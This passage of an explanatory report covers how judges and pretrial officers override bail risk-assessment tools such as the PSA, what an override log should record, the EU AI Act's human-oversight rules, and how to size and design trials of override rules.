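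Suppose Cole works 25 hours a week, and whether he falls above or below the cut-off depends on whether he is recorded as employed. The tool recommends release if the first officer records a job, and detention if the second officer records none. The judge releases him in both cases. The court's statistics would show agreement in the first case and a lenient override in the second, although the defendant and the judge's decision are the same.

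Some changes are deliberate. One officer told Riley that when a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, they would alter the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. They sometimes kept the new answers if they thought they were legitimate. Riley counts this as an override too. Unlike a formal override, it changes the score itself, so the judge sees a recommendation that appears to come straight from the tool.

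Sometimes there is no score. Officers in one place suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts held a missing interview against the client.

The officers had much the same motives as the judges. Some recommended jail for homeless heroin users because they feared the person would die if released, a danger the tool does not measure. Others feared blame. One officer refused to recommend release for people charged with rape, regardless of the tool's recommendation, and preferred to "let the judge override me". The officer and the judge can then each believe the other is the safeguard. If the judge mistakes the officer's recommendation for the tool's, she may think a statistical prediction supports detention when it supported release.

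Replacing the interview with the PSA's nine facts removes only some of this discretion. A manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state calculated PSA scores differently, and someone still has to decide which local crimes are "violent". In Kentucky, state-run call centres compute the scores, which makes training and supervision easier. But officers there also write reports on each defendant's past conduct and finances, and these can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

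### What to log

The log therefore has to track the recommendation from the first data entry to the judge's decision. Suppose the county's table recommends releasing 100 people, but officers recommend detaining them all. If the judge detains 80, a log that keeps only the officers' recommendations will show 80 agreements, even though those decisions are harsh overrides of the table's recommendations.

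| Field | Why the court needs it |
|---|---|
| Each fact entered, its source, who entered it and every earlier version | Shows whether someone changed the answers to move the score |
| Reason for any missing score | Separates a refusal from an interview that nobody arranged |
| Scores, and the version of the tool | Allows comparison of people with the same score |
| The table's recommendation, and the version of the table | Gives a fixed point for counting overrides |
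| The officer's recommendation, reason and notes | Shows overrides before the hearing, including informal ones |
| Whether and when the judge opened the printout | Separates agreement from not looking |
| Judge, date and lawyers present | Allows comparison between judges and kinds of hearing |
| The full decision, with bail amount and conditions | Reveals a curfew or monitor used in place of bail |
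| The judge's reason, the fact behind it and whether the tool counts that fact | Separates new information from a different view of the same facts |
| Any review, its date and its result | Shows whether review changes anything in time |
| Release date, days in jail, hearings attended and missed, new arrests | Allows a check on outcomes |
| Age, sex and race, stored apart from the judge's screen | Allows a check for unequal overrides |
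| The override rule in force that day | Makes a trial possible |

Software can fill in most of these fields, but not the reasons, which are also the least reliable entries. A log also lets managers watch their staff more closely. Riley warns that this reduces officers' autonomy, and that their judgment can be useful in unusual cases. When states or agencies suppress discretion at one stage, it may move to a later one.

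### The legal duty to keep a person in charge

In the European Union, any override rule a court chooses will soon have to comply with the AI Act. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

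The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance include AI-based tools that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The examples do not make clear whether a fixed checklist like the PSA counts as AI. The duty applies to such tools from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment postponed it from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports.

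A strict cap on overrides would be hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's right to override "in any particular situation", but a duty to give reasons would probably be acceptable. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is too short for a court that wants to learn from its overrides, because a case may last longer than that.

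Green, who ran the online experiments with Chen, argues that laws of this kind wrongly assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. He examined 41 policies from around the world and sees this assumption in all of them. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise that a person has discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Most research suggests that people can't reliably recognise and correct these errors. They tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Checking the system is also difficult because an agency adopted it for predicting better than people do.

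His second objection is that a law requiring human oversight lets an agency adopt a poor tool and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong. Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving decisions, which they can do only by changing some decisions, but it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

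One reply to Green is that Dane County's commissioners did better than the automatic recommendations, a result that appeared after his article. Green also mentions an Allegheny County evaluation in which staff caught many of the tool's errors. So people can sometimes correct an algorithm, perhaps especially when they have information it lacks. But the mid-Atlantic findings support Green, and they come from bail judges rather than online workers.

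There are also reasons other than accuracy to let judges override the tool. A judge may show mercy to a 19-year-old whose risk the tool has estimated correctly, or hear an argument that the defendant has a right to make. Green accepts that discretion has this value and doesn't want to hand decisions to machines. But he argues that policymakers shouldn't count on discretion to make a bad tool safe, which seems right.

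Article 14 may also address the less common problem in bail courts. It warns against relying too much on the output, but seeing the PSA changed few decisions in Utah and Dane County. A court could make every judge aware of automation bias and still do nothing about harmful overrides. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the systems' suppliers while neglecting the design of the tool and the setting in which people use it.

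Green would require an agency to show in writing that its tool is suitable and that its form of human oversight works, and then to get public approval before using the tool. A very strict version of this rule would be self-defeating, because a court can't collect evidence on how its own judges override a tool until they have one. A limited trial with a published plan and an end date would let the court collect that evidence.

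### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose that judges in a county grant release on recognizance in 20% of the cases in which the tool recommends it. The county wants to know whether requiring a written reason for harsh overrides would raise this to 28%, which is as large as the change that Imai and colleagues found in Utah when judges saw the PSA. Half of the cases would come under the new rule and half under the old one. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

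**16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²**

Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The factor of 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 20% to 28%, the formula gives 16 × 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 0.08², or about 460.

| Change the trial should detect | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
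| Release rises from 20% to 28% | 460 |
| Release rises from 20% to 24% | 1,700 |
| Rearrest rises from 27% to 31% | 2,100 |
| Rearrest rises from 27% to 28% | 32,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The 460 cases include only people whom the tool recommends releasing. If those people make up two-thirds of all defendants, the county needs about 1,400 cases in total. A county of Dane's size would take about nine months to reach that number, and more than 30 years to detect a one-point rise in rearrests.

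The county can still estimate a rough upper limit on the harm. If the rule frees eight more people out of every 100 and 27% of them are rearrested, that adds about two rearrests per 100 defendants. If they are twice as risky, it adds about four. The true increase would be smaller, because some of these people would have posted bail and been rearrested anyway. This estimate is more useful than a comparison of rearrest rates with far too few defendants to settle anything.

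These figures assume that each case gets its rule at random. The county can test written reasons this way, because the software can require them in some cases and not in others. But a judge who gets a feedback report will remember it in later cases, so the county would have to give feedback to some judges and not others. That requires many more cases, because each judge's decisions resemble one another.

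If differences between judges account for 5% of the variation in decisions, the number of cases has to be multiplied by 1 + 0.05 × (cases per judge − 1). With 50 cases per judge, each group needs about 1,600 cases instead of 460, which takes 32 judges. With 200 cases per judge, each group needs about 5,000 cases and still needs 26 judges. Running the trial longer hardly reduces the number of judges required, so only a large city or a whole state could test feedback properly.

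### Why judges may behave differently in a trial

A trial can have enough cases and still give the wrong answer about what will happen when the whole court adopts the change. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes three ways in which a judge's willingness to follow a tool may depend on the design of the trial:

- **Exposure.** Judges like to be consistent. One who sees the tool in only half of her cases may largely ignore it, but come to rely on it if she sees it every time.
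- **Capacity.** A judge can respond to only so many warnings. The more high-risk scores she sees, the less attention she may pay to each.
- **Trust.** A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop following it.

Suppose that a judge would release people in 30 of every 100 cases in which the tool recommends cash bail, and otherwise agrees with the tool. Suppose also that half of all printouts carry a high-risk warning. The table shows two invented judges who respond identically in a trial where they receive the printout in half of their cases.

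| What drives the judge | Disagreements in which she follows the tool, in the trial | Effect measured in the trial | Disagreements in which she follows the tool, in full use | Effect in full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40% | 12 points | 60% | 18 points |
| Capacity | 40% | 12 points | 30% | 9 points |

A county that saw only the 12 points could not tell whether to expect 18 points or nine. Imai and colleagues checked whether one case in Dane County affected the next and found no significant sign of it. But their test compared different orders of the same cases. The share of cases with a printout is the same in any order, so the test would miss an effect that depends on that share.

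In the paper's simulations, changing the design altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-White women but hardly at all for White men. Nobody has yet shown that real judges behave as these models assume. The trust model is the least likely to apply to bail now, because judges rarely learn how a case turned out. If a court introduced feedback, its judges would see that 54 of the 300 people released on the tool's advice missed court, and they might conclude that the tool had failed, even though its scores had predicted that 60 would.

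The paper recommends randomizing the judges as well as the cases, so that some judges see the tool in every case and others in few or none. A state with enough judges could do this. A single county could instead run each rule for several months at a time, in random order, and exclude the first few weeks of each period from the analysis because judges would still be adjusting.

A county could also keep a small trial going after it adopts a rule. If the software leaves the written reason optional in a random 10% of cases, judges work under almost the same conditions as if the rule applied to every case. In a county of Dane's size, about two years of cases would be enough to detect an eight-point effect on release. The county could then compare one two-year period with the next to see whether the effect was fading, as it did in Kentucky and Virginia.
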